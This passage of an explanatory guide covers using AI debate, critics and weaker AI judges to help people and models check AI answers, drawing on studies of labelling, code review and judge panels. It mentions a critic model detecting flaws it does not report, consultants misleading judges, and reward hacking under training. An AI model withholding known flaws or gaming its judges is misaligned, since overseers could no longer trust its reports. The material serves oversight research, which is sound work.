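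Extra judges add little accuracy for their cost. If each labeller is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a gain of five points for three times the labour. Participants in the debate experiment earned an average of £16.93 an hour, and sessions in a separate study of contested claims averaged 11 minutes. At that pay and length, one verdict costs about £3 and a panel of three about £9, before the cost of generating the debate.

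Confidence can also help a team decide which labels to keep. Carro and colleagues pooled judgements made after debates and found that 61% were correct. Among judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were correct, but only 28% met that threshold. A team that can tolerate one wrong label in four could accept the confident labels and send the rest to an expert.

### Claims on which people already have opinions

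The 11-minute figure comes from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). The researchers screened 650 people to find 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. In each session, a participant judged a claim before and after hearing from one or two AI advisers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, and in others, one copy argued a randomly chosen side. The advisers had reference sources to cite, and participants could question them over three rounds.

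Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debate sessions and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancy sessions. In the published version of the study, Rahman and colleagues added claims about climate change and found that debate outperformed consultancy by 4% to 10% across the two subjects.

Debate's lead came almost entirely from people who started with the right answer and kept it. Among participants with mainstream views, 8.6% of debate sessions ended with someone abandoning a correct answer, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions. At changing wrong answers, debate was not significantly better than consultancy. The lead was also uneven. It was 15 points for people with mainstream views, but less than five points for sceptics, which was not statistically significant. (Sceptics improved under both protocols.)

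The consultancy sessions show how much people defer to a single adviser. When the consultant was right, 75% of participants who had been wrong switched to the right answer, but when the consultant was wrong, 51% of those who had been right switched to the wrong one. If people had responded only to the quality of the evidence, far fewer should have switched to the wrong answer.

Debate also made people's confidence more informative than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence in an answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate sessions scored 0.231 and consultancy sessions 0.335. So after a consultancy, a team would have done better to give every verdict a 50% chance of being right than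 to take people's confidence at face value.

### Signs that people are being persuaded and not informed

A labelling team can check its own data for these problems by mixing in questions with known answers and recording a verdict before and after each debate.

- People switch from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right. In Carro and colleagues' consultancy sessions, 18 people went from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right. This is the most useful sign, because overall accuracy can look stable while many individual verdicts change.
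- Confidence rises and accuracy does not. Letting labellers do their own research is not a sure remedy. In the main experiment of *Confirmation bias*, participants searched online and became more confident in an AI system's answers, even when the answers were wrong.
- Verdicts depend on presentation, as they did on speaking order in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Showing half the labellers the arguments in reverse order costs nothing and reveals the effect.
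- Labellers can't say which evidence settled the question. Rahman and colleagues required a written justification with every final verdict. "The second debater quoted the trial and the numbers matched" is a good reason, whereas "the second debater seemed more certain" is a warning.
- What people learned does not carry over. Someone who has learned from a debate that supersonic airliners once carried passengers should also do better on another question about them. Carro and colleagues tested this with 89 people, who scored 58.4% on the related question. Carro and colleagues read this as a sign that the benefit transfers, but the score was not significantly above chance.

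One-sided evidence is harder to detect because the transcript doesn't show what was left out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that many of the errors in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent with access to the same material can bring that evidence up, but this protection fails if both debaters lack the evidence or both have a reason to omit it.

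### When to use debate for labelling

Debate suits questions with a definite answer where a debater can show the labeller the deciding evidence, such as a clause in a contract or an entry in a log. It also suits teams whose labellers currently hear from one AI that may be wrong. Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that hearing an opposing argument would stop many of these labellers from giving up correct answers.

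Debate is a poor choice when labellers already do well unaided, or when they can't check the deciding evidence. In the second case they have to take each side at its word, which gives the better speaker an advantage. Debate is also risky on questions where most labellers share a false belief, since neither debate nor voting brought such groups above chance. If the model is more accurate than people who have read a debate, and the team has good independent reasons to trust it, the team should use the model's answer and have its labellers do spot checks. To find errors in one answer, a single critique may be enough.

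A sensible first trial would use one short argument per side, quotations that software has matched to their source, and a random speaking order. Three labellers would vote without talking to each other. A comparison group would see the same quotations without the arguments, to show whether the arguments help. More rounds can wait until a trial shows that they improve verdicts. Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from a second round. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that, with AI judges, most of the benefit came from the critic's first message and removing the rebuttals barely changed the labels.

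The human studies described here all used free-form debate, in which debaters can argue however they like, though the rules may limit the length of a turn. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this format. The theorems cover more tightly structured protocols, so a team that gets good labels from free-form debate has no evidence about the guarantees. It also has no evidence about debaters trained to win against its own labellers, since Rahman's and Carro's debaters were ordinary models following a prompt.

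## Using AI critics to help people find mistakes

A simpler version of debate keeps only Bob's first objection. An AI critic points out what looks wrong in an answer, and a person checks the objection and decides. In the budget example, Bob names one line, the finance officer compares it with the invoice, and Alice never replies. This use doesn't depend on any guarantee, because nobody is training two players towards an equilibrium. It works if people find more mistakes with the critic than without it, for an acceptable amount of time and money, and a team can measure that directly.

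### The first experiments

Bowman and colleagues' 2022 sandwiching experiment is a useful baseline because it had no critic, only a chatbot that people could question. Participants answered multiple-choice exam questions, or questions about a long story that they had five minutes to read. The chatbot was unreliable, with best scores of 66% on the exam questions and 67% on the stories. People scored 57% and 49% on their own, and 75% and 77% with the chatbot. Some participants asked about each option in a separate conversation to expose inconsistencies. Others asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the story.

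These results come from only eight people. Bowman and colleagues dropped the best of the five participants on each task, because that person had outscored the model without help. They also showed participants the right answer after each question, feedback that no real supervisor would have. On the exam questions, mean confidence rose from 54% to 80%, and participants went from slightly underconfident to overconfident.

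In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise summaries. Labellers listed every flaw they could find in a summary, with or without eight suggestions from the model. With the suggestions, they found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. Most of the extra flaws were minor.

To test whether labellers had been accepting bad suggestions, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to detect. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critic and 27% without it. The summaries' writers judged 71% of the assisted objections valid and 73% of the unassisted ones, so the additional objections were about as good as the rest.

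OpenAI then moved on to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The researchers paid contractors to insert bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each one. They then trained a critic, CriticGPT, on contractors' ratings of its objections. CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code alone, although those contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote more complete reviews than those working alone. Their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist.

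McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first labeller had rated "flawless". When the critic raised a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critic's objection to hand, and in 24% of cases lowered the rating substantially. Without a critic, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The comparison is biased in the critic's favour, because the 24% covers only answers it had already flagged. If it flagged half of the answers, for example, the figure for the whole set would be 12%.

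None of these studies tested whether better labels produced a better model. McAleese and colleagues considered that experiment too expensive. They warned that a critic could introduce consistent errors into the labels.

### Setting up a critic

A labelling or review team can adapt these methods in four steps.

1. Prompt a critic before training one. Ask it to quote the passage it objects to and then explain the flaw, so that the labeller knows where to look. Ordinary ChatGPT, prompted in this way, also caught more inserted bugs than the contractors did.
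2. Insert known errors and measure the catch rate, which is the share of those errors that the critic identifies. People should edit plausible mistakes into real answers and record each one. McAleese and colleagues asked for bugs that a critic missed in at least one of three attempts, which made them subtler. The team should also keep a separate set of natural errors, since inserted bugs tend to be more severe and harder for people to spot.
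3. Set how many objections the critic may raise per answer.
4. Check whether labellers still look for themselves. Include some errors that the critic is known to miss, and compare how often labellers find them with its objections shown and hidden.

The inserted errors will also help if the team later trains its critic. McAleese and colleagues found that critics they trained only on unmodified code did much worse. They suspect this was because raters agreed less about which objections were good when they had no known bug to refer to.

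### Real flaws and invented ones

A critic that raises more objections catches more real flaws but also invents more. McAleese and colleagues controlled this tradeoff with a search over 28 candidate critiques, scoring each by its predicted human rating plus a bonus for every passage it objected to. Increasing the bonus raised the average from two objections per critique to five. They did not know which bonus would produce the best training data, because testing each one would take a separate training run.

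*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for deciding when a reviewer that people use at work should show them an objection. The value of showing it is the chance that it is right times the loss it would prevent, minus the effort of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the harm of a false alarm.

The following numbers are invented to show how the trade-off works. Suppose that 20 answers in a batch of 100 contain one serious error each. A labeller alone spends six minutes on each answer, catches nine errors and wrongly marks down three sound answers. The critic has two settings:

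- The short list has 30 objections, of which 12 are right. The labeller accepts 11 of these and two of the false ones, then finds three of the eight errors that the critic missed.
- The long list has 150 objections, of which 16 are right. The labeller accepts 15 of these and 13 of the false ones, then finds one of the remaining four errors.

Checking an objection takes two minutes, or four if the labeller hasn't read the whole answer. Each false objection the labeller accepts is about a different sound answer.

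| Method (invented numbers) | Errors caught, of 20 | Sound answers marked down | Correct labels, of 100 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One labeller, no critic | 9 | 3 | 86 | 600 |
| Two labellers, no critic; either can reject | 14 | 6 | 88 | 1,200 |
| Short list, labeller reads everything | 14 | 5 | 89 | 660 |
| Long list, labeller reads everything | 16 | 16 | 80 | 900 |
| Short list, labeller checks only the objections | 11 | 2 | 89 | 120 |

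The long list catches the most errors but produces the worst labels, so a team that reported only its catch rate would choose the wrong setting.

The rule from Trębacz and colleagues gives a cut-off. Suppose an objection takes two minutes to check, catching an error saves 30 minutes of later work, and a false alarm wastes another five. An objection with probability *p* of being right then saves 30*p* − 2 − 5(1 − *p*) minutes on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 20%. On the short list, 40% of the objections are right, so each saves seven minutes on average. The long list adds 120 objections, of which only four are right, so each added objection loses the team about six minutes on average.

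In the last row of the table, checking only the critic's objections gives as many correct labels as reading everything, in less than a fifth of the time, so labellers have little reason to stay vigilant. This shortcut may be sensible for a single batch of labels, but it is riskier for training data. Every error the critic misses gets through, and if those errors are all of one kind, the model will learn to make them.

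### Flaws that a model detects but does not report

A critic may also fail to report a flaw it can detect. Saunders and colleagues tested for this by comparing two ways of using one model to choose the better of two answers. In the first, the model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and the answer less likely to have one won. In the second, the model wrote an objection to each answer, people judged how serious the objections were, and the answer with the less serious objection won. If the first method picks better answers, the model has information about their quality that its objections don't convey.

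The first method did better on summaries and logic puzzles, and worse on addition and reading comprehension. Larger models did not consistently close the gap. Jan Leike, who worked on both OpenAI studies, called the gap "surprisingly small" in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. The gap does not clearly show hidden knowledge because, as Saunders and colleagues point out, a model might recognise the style of a careless writer without having noticed any particular mistake.

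A team can use the gap between a critic's verdicts and its objections without knowing what causes it. The team can ask the critic for both a yes-or-no verdict and an objection, and send an answer to a second reviewer if the critic calls it flawed but gives an objection that doesn't hold up.

### Whether people still look for themselves

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, studies what to show people who check an AI's work. People and an AI rater with a search engine judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Complementarity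 means that people and AI make different mistakes, so a combination can be more accurate than either alone.

Jain and colleagues then gave raters different parts of the AI's output on the uncertain sentences. Search results and quoted evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI's verdict was right and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right but made raters significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Showing two opposing arguments side by side, as in a one-round debate, had no significant effect whether the AI was right or wrong, and raters did significantly better with the evidence alone. A fact-checking critic should therefore show the source that contradicts a claim and leave out its own verdict.

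With evidence, the combined system reached 91.3%. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round with more experienced raters, evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence reduced accuracy. A team should therefore repeat its tests as its raters improve.

The gains have been hard to reproduce on other tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, combined human and AI answers by confidence and improved on the AI alone by only 0.4 percentage points. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested 3,957 items, including plans by AI agents that might be unsafe. Unaided groups of three people were right and the AI was wrong on 12.7% of the items, so people had plenty to correct.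 But on the items the AI got wrong, raters who saw three candidate answers from it were right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for unaided raters. They also recognised fewer of the unsafe plans, 81.2% compared with 89.7%. Overall accuracy barely changed, so measuring only that would have missed the problem.

Shi and colleagues showed people possible answers, which invites more deference than a list of flaws does, but a list of flaws still affects where people look. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed code, and some of them started from a review by GPT-4. Those who did kept 89% of the issues it raised and concentrated on the lines it had flagged. They found more trivial problems than the others but no more serious ones, and saved no time. GPT-4 was a much weaker critic than current models. A better critic would flag more of the serious problems,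 but it might make people even less likely to check the lines it didn't flag.

A team also can't rely on labellers to notice this themselves. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface for checking an AI agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

### Critics in everyday code review

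AI critics are now routine in software companies, where they comment on pull requests (proposed changes to a program). By the end of 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was checking every pull request inside the company and more than 100,000 a day outside it. Unlike CriticGPT, it can search the whole codebase and run code. Trębacz and colleagues found that this led it to catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms. They accepted a lower catch rate to keep false alarms down, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many.

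Anthropic's AI code reviewer uses several agents to look for bugs, then tries to verify each bug before reporting it. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the reviewer raises issues in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, and the company's engineers mark fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. InfoQ (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%.

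Independent figures are less favorable. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a commercial reviewer, and found that developers accepted 36.4% and rejected 56.3%. These results differ from Anthropic's figure partly because the two use different counting rules. The CodeRabbit study included only comments that developers had responded to, and a rejected comment could be redundant or out of scope rather than false. Anthropic's figure does not count ignored findings as incorrect.

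Other common measures have similar weaknesses:

- Reactions come from a small minority of users. OpenAI reports that over 80% of reactions to its reviewer's comments are positive, but *HalluJudge* (2026) cites earlier research in which only about 5% of comments received explicit feedback.
- A resolved comment may not mean a repaired bug. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that developers can close a discussion without fixing the problem.
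- Code changes are better evidence, but they don't reveal what the critic missed. At OpenAI, authors changed their code after 53% of comments on human-written pull requests and 46% of comments on those written entirely by its coding agent, Codex.

OpenAI also measured how many known issues its reviewer could find again, but an earlier AI reviewer had raised those issues. Inserted bugs are still the better test because someone other than the critic chose them.

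It isn't clear that critics save reviewers' time either. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and found no link between using AI review and having less difficulty keeping up with pull requests. (Teams with the longest queues may also be the keenest to adopt it.)

Some companies respond to the workload by removing the human reviewer. Meta's system, described in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026), lets a code change through without human review if an AI rates it safe with a confidence of at least eight out of ten. The AI then acts as a judge instead of a critic, so we can learn little about the system's safety from evidence that critics help people.

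### What critics owe to debate

A sceptic could call all this ordinary product work, and software companies probably would have built AI reviewers even if nobody had ever proposed debate. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) traces automated review back to tools such as Review Bot, which brought the results of static analysis (checking a program without running it) into code review.

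Research on critics does explicitly draw on oversight theory. Saunders and colleagues present critiques as a simple form of the assistance that debate and amplification call for. They share the premise that checking an alleged flaw is easier than finding one, and defend it with an analogy to complexity theory. McAleese and colleagues describe their critic as the first step of recursive reward modelling, a relative of amplification in which people use AI assistants to help train better assistants. Trębacz, who worked on CriticGPT, credits it with shaping OpenAI's later reviewer. Trębacz's talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, which has the same title as the 2025 article, presents that reviewer as scalable oversight in practice.

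But both studies left out most of debate's features. The answer's author doesn't reply, and the critic's reward comes from human ratings of its objections, not from beating an opponent. Neither study uses the PSPACE theorem or anything like it. Researchers have since restored some of these parts by having AI judges assess the critics or by training critics against the answer's author, but those versions need their own evidence.

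Oversight research has had more influence on how people test critics than on how they build them. A company selling a code reviewer has good reason to count how many of its comments users accept. It has less reason to plant errors that its product misses, or to find out whether customers have stopped looking for errors themselves. Trębacz and colleagues do check for one such problem. The same underlying model writes and reviews code at OpenAI, so they compare how often the reviewer finds real issues in that model's code and in code written by people. They judge it similarly effective on both, but the 46% and 53% figures leave room for doubt because the two kinds of code may contain different numbers of bugs. A safety team with a limited budget should buy or prompt an existing critic and spend its money on tests like these.

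## Using debate to grade answers with a weaker AI judge

A person can check one critique in a few minutes, but a developer who needs a hundred thousand grades can't pay people to do them all. Developers usually use an AI judge instead, often a weaker model than the one it grades. In the budget example, the judge would replace the finance officer. It would read the proposed total and a critic's objection, then approve or reject the total.

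This use of debate doesn't involve training the debaters, so the debate only has to produce better labels than the judge would alone and cost less than a better judge.

A judge can approve a wrong answer (a false approval) or reject a right one (a false rejection). False approvals are usually worse if the labels will later serve as rewards, because they train a model to treat flawed work as acceptable, whereas false rejections only withhold reward from good work.

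### The 2024 experiments

Kenton and colleagues ran a broad early test of AI judges in 2024. They took 128 questions from each of nine tasks and gave the judge two possible answers to each question. Gemini 1.5 Pro made the arguments, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers hid an article from the judge in three tasks and hid nothing in five others, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science. The remaining task used images.

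Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Debate did not always beat having the judge answer directly. When the judge could not see the article, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, but giving the judge the article helped more. When nothing was hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and the weakest and strongest judges both did worse.

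Letting the AI choose which answer to defend gave a more useful result. Judges who heard only the AI, acting as a consultant, were about as easily convinced by a wrong answer as by a right one. When an opponent argued against it, they rejected many more of the wrong answers and slightly more of the right ones. However, the opponent always had to disagree, so when the chosen answer was right, the judge had to reject a false objection to reach the correct verdict.

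### Letting the critic agree

Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal dropped that requirement in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, writes a solution. Another copy, the critic, decides whether to agree with it. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker judge labels the solution right or wrong.

The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The judge saw the same problem as the debaters.

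The researchers scored judges by macro-F1. F1 measures how well a judge identifies one class of answers. It is twice the number of answers in that class that the judge labels correctly, divided by the same figure plus all the judge's errors. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for right answers and the F1 for wrong answers. Here is an invented example with 100 answers, of which 60 are right:

| | Judge alone | Judge with a critic |
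|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved, of 60 | 55 | 54 |
| Wrong answers approved, of 40 | 24 | 14 |
| Accuracy | 71% | 80% |
| F1 for right answers | 110/139 = 0.79 | 108/128 = 0.84 |
| F1 for wrong answers | 32/61 = 0.52 | 52/72 = 0.72 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

A judge that approved every answer would be 60% accurate, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.38 because it would never identify a wrong answer.

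The next table gives the results, with false approvals as a share of all answers. "One critique" means the judge saw the solution and the critic's first message, but no further speeches.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Solution alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate | False approvals, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 16.0% → 8.7% |
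| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 18.3% → 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 27.7% → 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 13.5% → 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 13.3% → 14.9% |

Debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points with the larger Qwen models, 14.0 with Gemini and 15.7 with Opus. It made no significant difference with gpt-oss or the smaller Qwen models. Where debate helped, it cut false approvals by 7.3 to 10.0 points and barely changed false rejections. The Qwen3.5-35B judge approved about three in five wrong programs after a consultancy and about one in three after a debate.

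Rebuttals added nothing. On the three pairings that improved, full debate and a single critique led to the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. A critique and verdict on a programming problem cost about two cents with the larger Qwen models, compared with six cents for a full debate. With Opus, a puzzle cost $0.76 instead of $1.55. (These figures leave out the cost of writing the solution.)

### How large the gain is

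The 14-point gain on code depends partly on a poor consultancy baseline. The judge had instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own tests. When Elasky and colleagues removed those instructions, consultancy improved, debate hardly changed, and the gain fell to 7.3 points, which they consider the more reliable estimate. With the original instructions and a judge as strong as the debaters, the gain was 3.3 points. The simpler instructions made the gpt-oss judge worse, so a team should test its prompt on the judge it plans to use.

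In the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the team's own account of the work, a researcher from earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 penalises lenient judges even when they guess at random. Consultancy makes judges lenient, so debate might score higher without helping them tell right from wrong. The team calculated that this effect accounts for about one point of the 14-point gain on code. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points on code and about 11 on the puzzles.

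In June 2026 the team added three mathematics pairings and reported that debate helped on five of the eight pairings. One of the five is gpt-oss on mathematics, where the judge scored 0.75 with debate and 0.68 with consultancy. But the judge also scored 0.75 when it saw only the solution, so consultancy lowered its score and debate did not raise it. Adding one critique to the solution raised the judge's score by more than three points on only four of the eight pairings.

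### Why some judges benefit

Elasky and colleagues' explanation is that a critic helps the judge only if the critic classifies answers better than the judge does alone and the judge checks the critique instead of summarising it.

The published error rates imply that the critic's own macro-F1 was roughly 12 to 20 points higher than the judge scored alone on the three pairings that improved. On the other two, the gpt-oss critic scored lower than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic scored less than one point higher. Being better at checking solutions than at writing them isn't enough, because models had that advantage on all five pairings, including the two that didn't improve.

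To find out whether judges checked the critiques, the researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts and record whether each correct verdict rested on the judge's own work. In the pairings that improved, at least 91% of correct verdicts did when a critic was present. For the gpt-oss judge, the share fell from 67% when it saw only the solution to 16% when it also saw a critique. No person checked Opus's reviews, so the drop is more reliable than the exact percentages.

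Two transcripts show the difference. In one, the program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes added up to a requested total. The critic pointed out that a tree with *n* nodes has a total of at least 2*n* − 1, but the program accepted any total from *n* upwards. The Qwen judge made up a test with three nodes and a requested total of 3, found that the program built a tree with a total of 5, and rejected the program. In the other transcript, the critic pointed out that the program failed when the input was zero. The gpt-oss judge wrongly replied that the program had a special case for zero, and approved it with a stated confidence of 0.99.

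The researchers present this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so we can't tell from the data which one matters, or whether both reflect more capable models. The critic and judge also came from the same model family in every pairing and may share blind spots.

Evidence also suggests that even the better judges mostly follow the critic. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it gets right, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop occurs because critics err on harder problems. But the June update concludes that much of the judges' behaviour is probably rubber-stamping. On the three pairings that improved, judges that saw a critique scored within three points of the critic.

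A team that trusts the critic can accept its verdict and skip the judge. The judge is worth keeping only if it catches some of the critic's errors, or if the team has reason to doubt the critic's honesty.

### An audit before use

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's advantage on a small labelled sample before using debate. A fuller version would have five steps:

1. Collect about 200 answers that the model wrote for the real task, with plenty of wrong ones, and establish which are right by some other means. Check these labels carefully. On an earlier programming benchmark, debate appeared to raise false approvals to 90%, compared with 30% for the solution alone. The researchers traced this to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions.
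2. Collect verdicts from the judge alone, the critic alone, the judge with one critique, and the strongest judge the team can afford. Report false approvals and false rejections as well as macro-F1.
3. Test whether the judge checks critiques. Write plausible false objections to some right answers and false endorsements of some wrong ones, and see how often the judge accepts them.
4. Keep the raw outputs. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, pairing a very small judge with much stronger ones for a debate raised accuracy by about 30 points. But the software counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and kept no record of how often this happened, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate.
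5. Repeat the audit after any change of model, prompt or task.

If the critic is no better than the judge alone, the team should look for a better critic, since more rounds are unlikely to help. If the critic is better and the judge checks its claims, one critique is a good choice. If the critic is better but the judge accepts its claims without checking them, the team can use the critic's verdicts directly or try another judge.

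A sample of 120 puzzles can reveal a large gain but not a small one. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini's 14-point gain ran from 6 to 23 points. Even with nearly 1,000 programming problems, the experiments could not reliably detect gains smaller than about three to five points.

### When the experts settle the disagreement themselves

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) went further and let both expert models change their answers. The two strong models separately answered difficult multiple-choice questions, most at graduate level. The researchers kept 620 cases in which the models disagreed and exactly one was right.

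In the debate condition, each model defended its original answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the crux (the premise or step where their arguments differed), and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. A much weaker model, GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B, then gave the final answer.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 19.6% |
| Weak judge after a debate | 49.2% |
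| Weak judge after two separate opinions | 57.0% |
| Weak judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The more accurate expert, with no judge | 64.6% |

Debate did no better than picking one of the two experts at random, which would have scored 50% because one of them was always right. The advantage of cooperation depended on the judge. In a comparison using one pair of experts, disagreement resolution led by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but debate led by about three points with stronger ones.

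The judge contributed very little to the 62.1%. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini adopted their joint answer at least 99.5% of the time. The figure therefore mostly measures how often two cooperative experts reach the correct answer through discussion. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts follow instructions and reason reliably, and they accept that a dishonest model would defeat either method. A team that trusts its models could instead use a small labelled sample to identify the more accurate expert, then use that expert alone. That would have beaten disagreement resolution with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, but not with the other pair, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking.

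These results conflict with Elasky and colleagues' results less than they seem to. Jiang and colleagues' debaters had to defend their original answers even after reading a better argument, whereas Elasky and colleagues' critic could side with the proposer from the start. Many of the exam questions also required specialist knowledge that the judge lacked, while a judge of code can work through a counterexample step by step. A judge that scores 20% alone may be too weak to check anything, and similar weakness may explain why debates made Carro and colleagues' small Gemma judge less accurate.

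Neither study tests the adversarial game that debate theory describes. The commenter who objected to macro-F1 called Elasky and colleagues' version a "scaffolded grader" because the critic can win by agreeing. This isn't a problem for a team that only wants better grades.

### Why more judges add little

Several judges can also vote on a verdict or debate it among themselves. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested both methods with 16 small open models, which were given the reference answer and marked answers right or wrong. The best single judge, Phi-4, was correct 89.55% of the time. The best panel of three was correct 89.61% of the time, a gain of 0.06 percentage points for three times the work. The best debate, which used Qwen3-4B, was correct 87.04% of the time, slightly below the 87.81% that the same model achieved alone.

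Laddha and colleagues suggest that a bare verdict of right or wrong gives judges little to discuss, so a confident but mistaken judge can talk the others out of a correct verdict. Their result is weak evidence against using a critic, because the debaters were no stronger than the judges and every judge already had the answer key. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, also got mixed results from a panel of three agents running on the same model. Across six fact-checking benchmarks, the panel clearly beat a single judge on two and lost on one, and the results on the other three were inconclusive. The single judge was a different model variant, so the debate may not explain all of these differences. The second round of arguments added little new.

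Panels of judges do less well than hoped mainly because their members make the same mistakes. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven model families, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most about 2.6 independent judges.

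The best single judge matched or beat Kohli's panel on all three main datasets. On one of them, when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 91% of the time, whereas independent judges who all agreed would almost certainly have been right. The task in that dataset was to decide how one sentence relates to another, and the correct label was the one most of 100 people chose, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreements.

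Using better judges does not solve the problem of shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.56 among the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The three averaged about 92% accuracy, but together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Across all the leading models tested, those from different companies shared errors about as much as those from the same company.

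Combining six leading models with five small open ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the combined panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On a second benchmark, about safety, the combined panel scored higher, 71.3% to 68.0%. More independent votes don't guarantee better verdicts, and a team needs trusted labels from its own task to choose a panel.

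Because judges share errors, a team analysing its audit can't treat ten judges' votes on 100 answers as 1,000 independent observations. In up to 28% of their comparisons between systems, Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference when they treated every vote as independent but not when they counted each answer once.

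## Training with an opposing critic to reduce reward hacking

An audit of a judge measures how well it grades a model's current answers. Once training uses the judge's verdicts as rewards, those answers change, and a critic that worked at the start may miss the new mistakes. Debate training therefore trains the critic too, rewarding it whenever the judge rejects an answer.

### How a debate becomes a reward

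Google DeepMind's August 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues is the most thorough test of this idea so far. One training step works like this:

1. Alice, the solver, gets a mathematics problem. She reasons privately and then writes a solution.
2. Bob, the critic, reads the problem and the solution, but not Alice's private reasoning. He also reasons privately, then writes a short critique.
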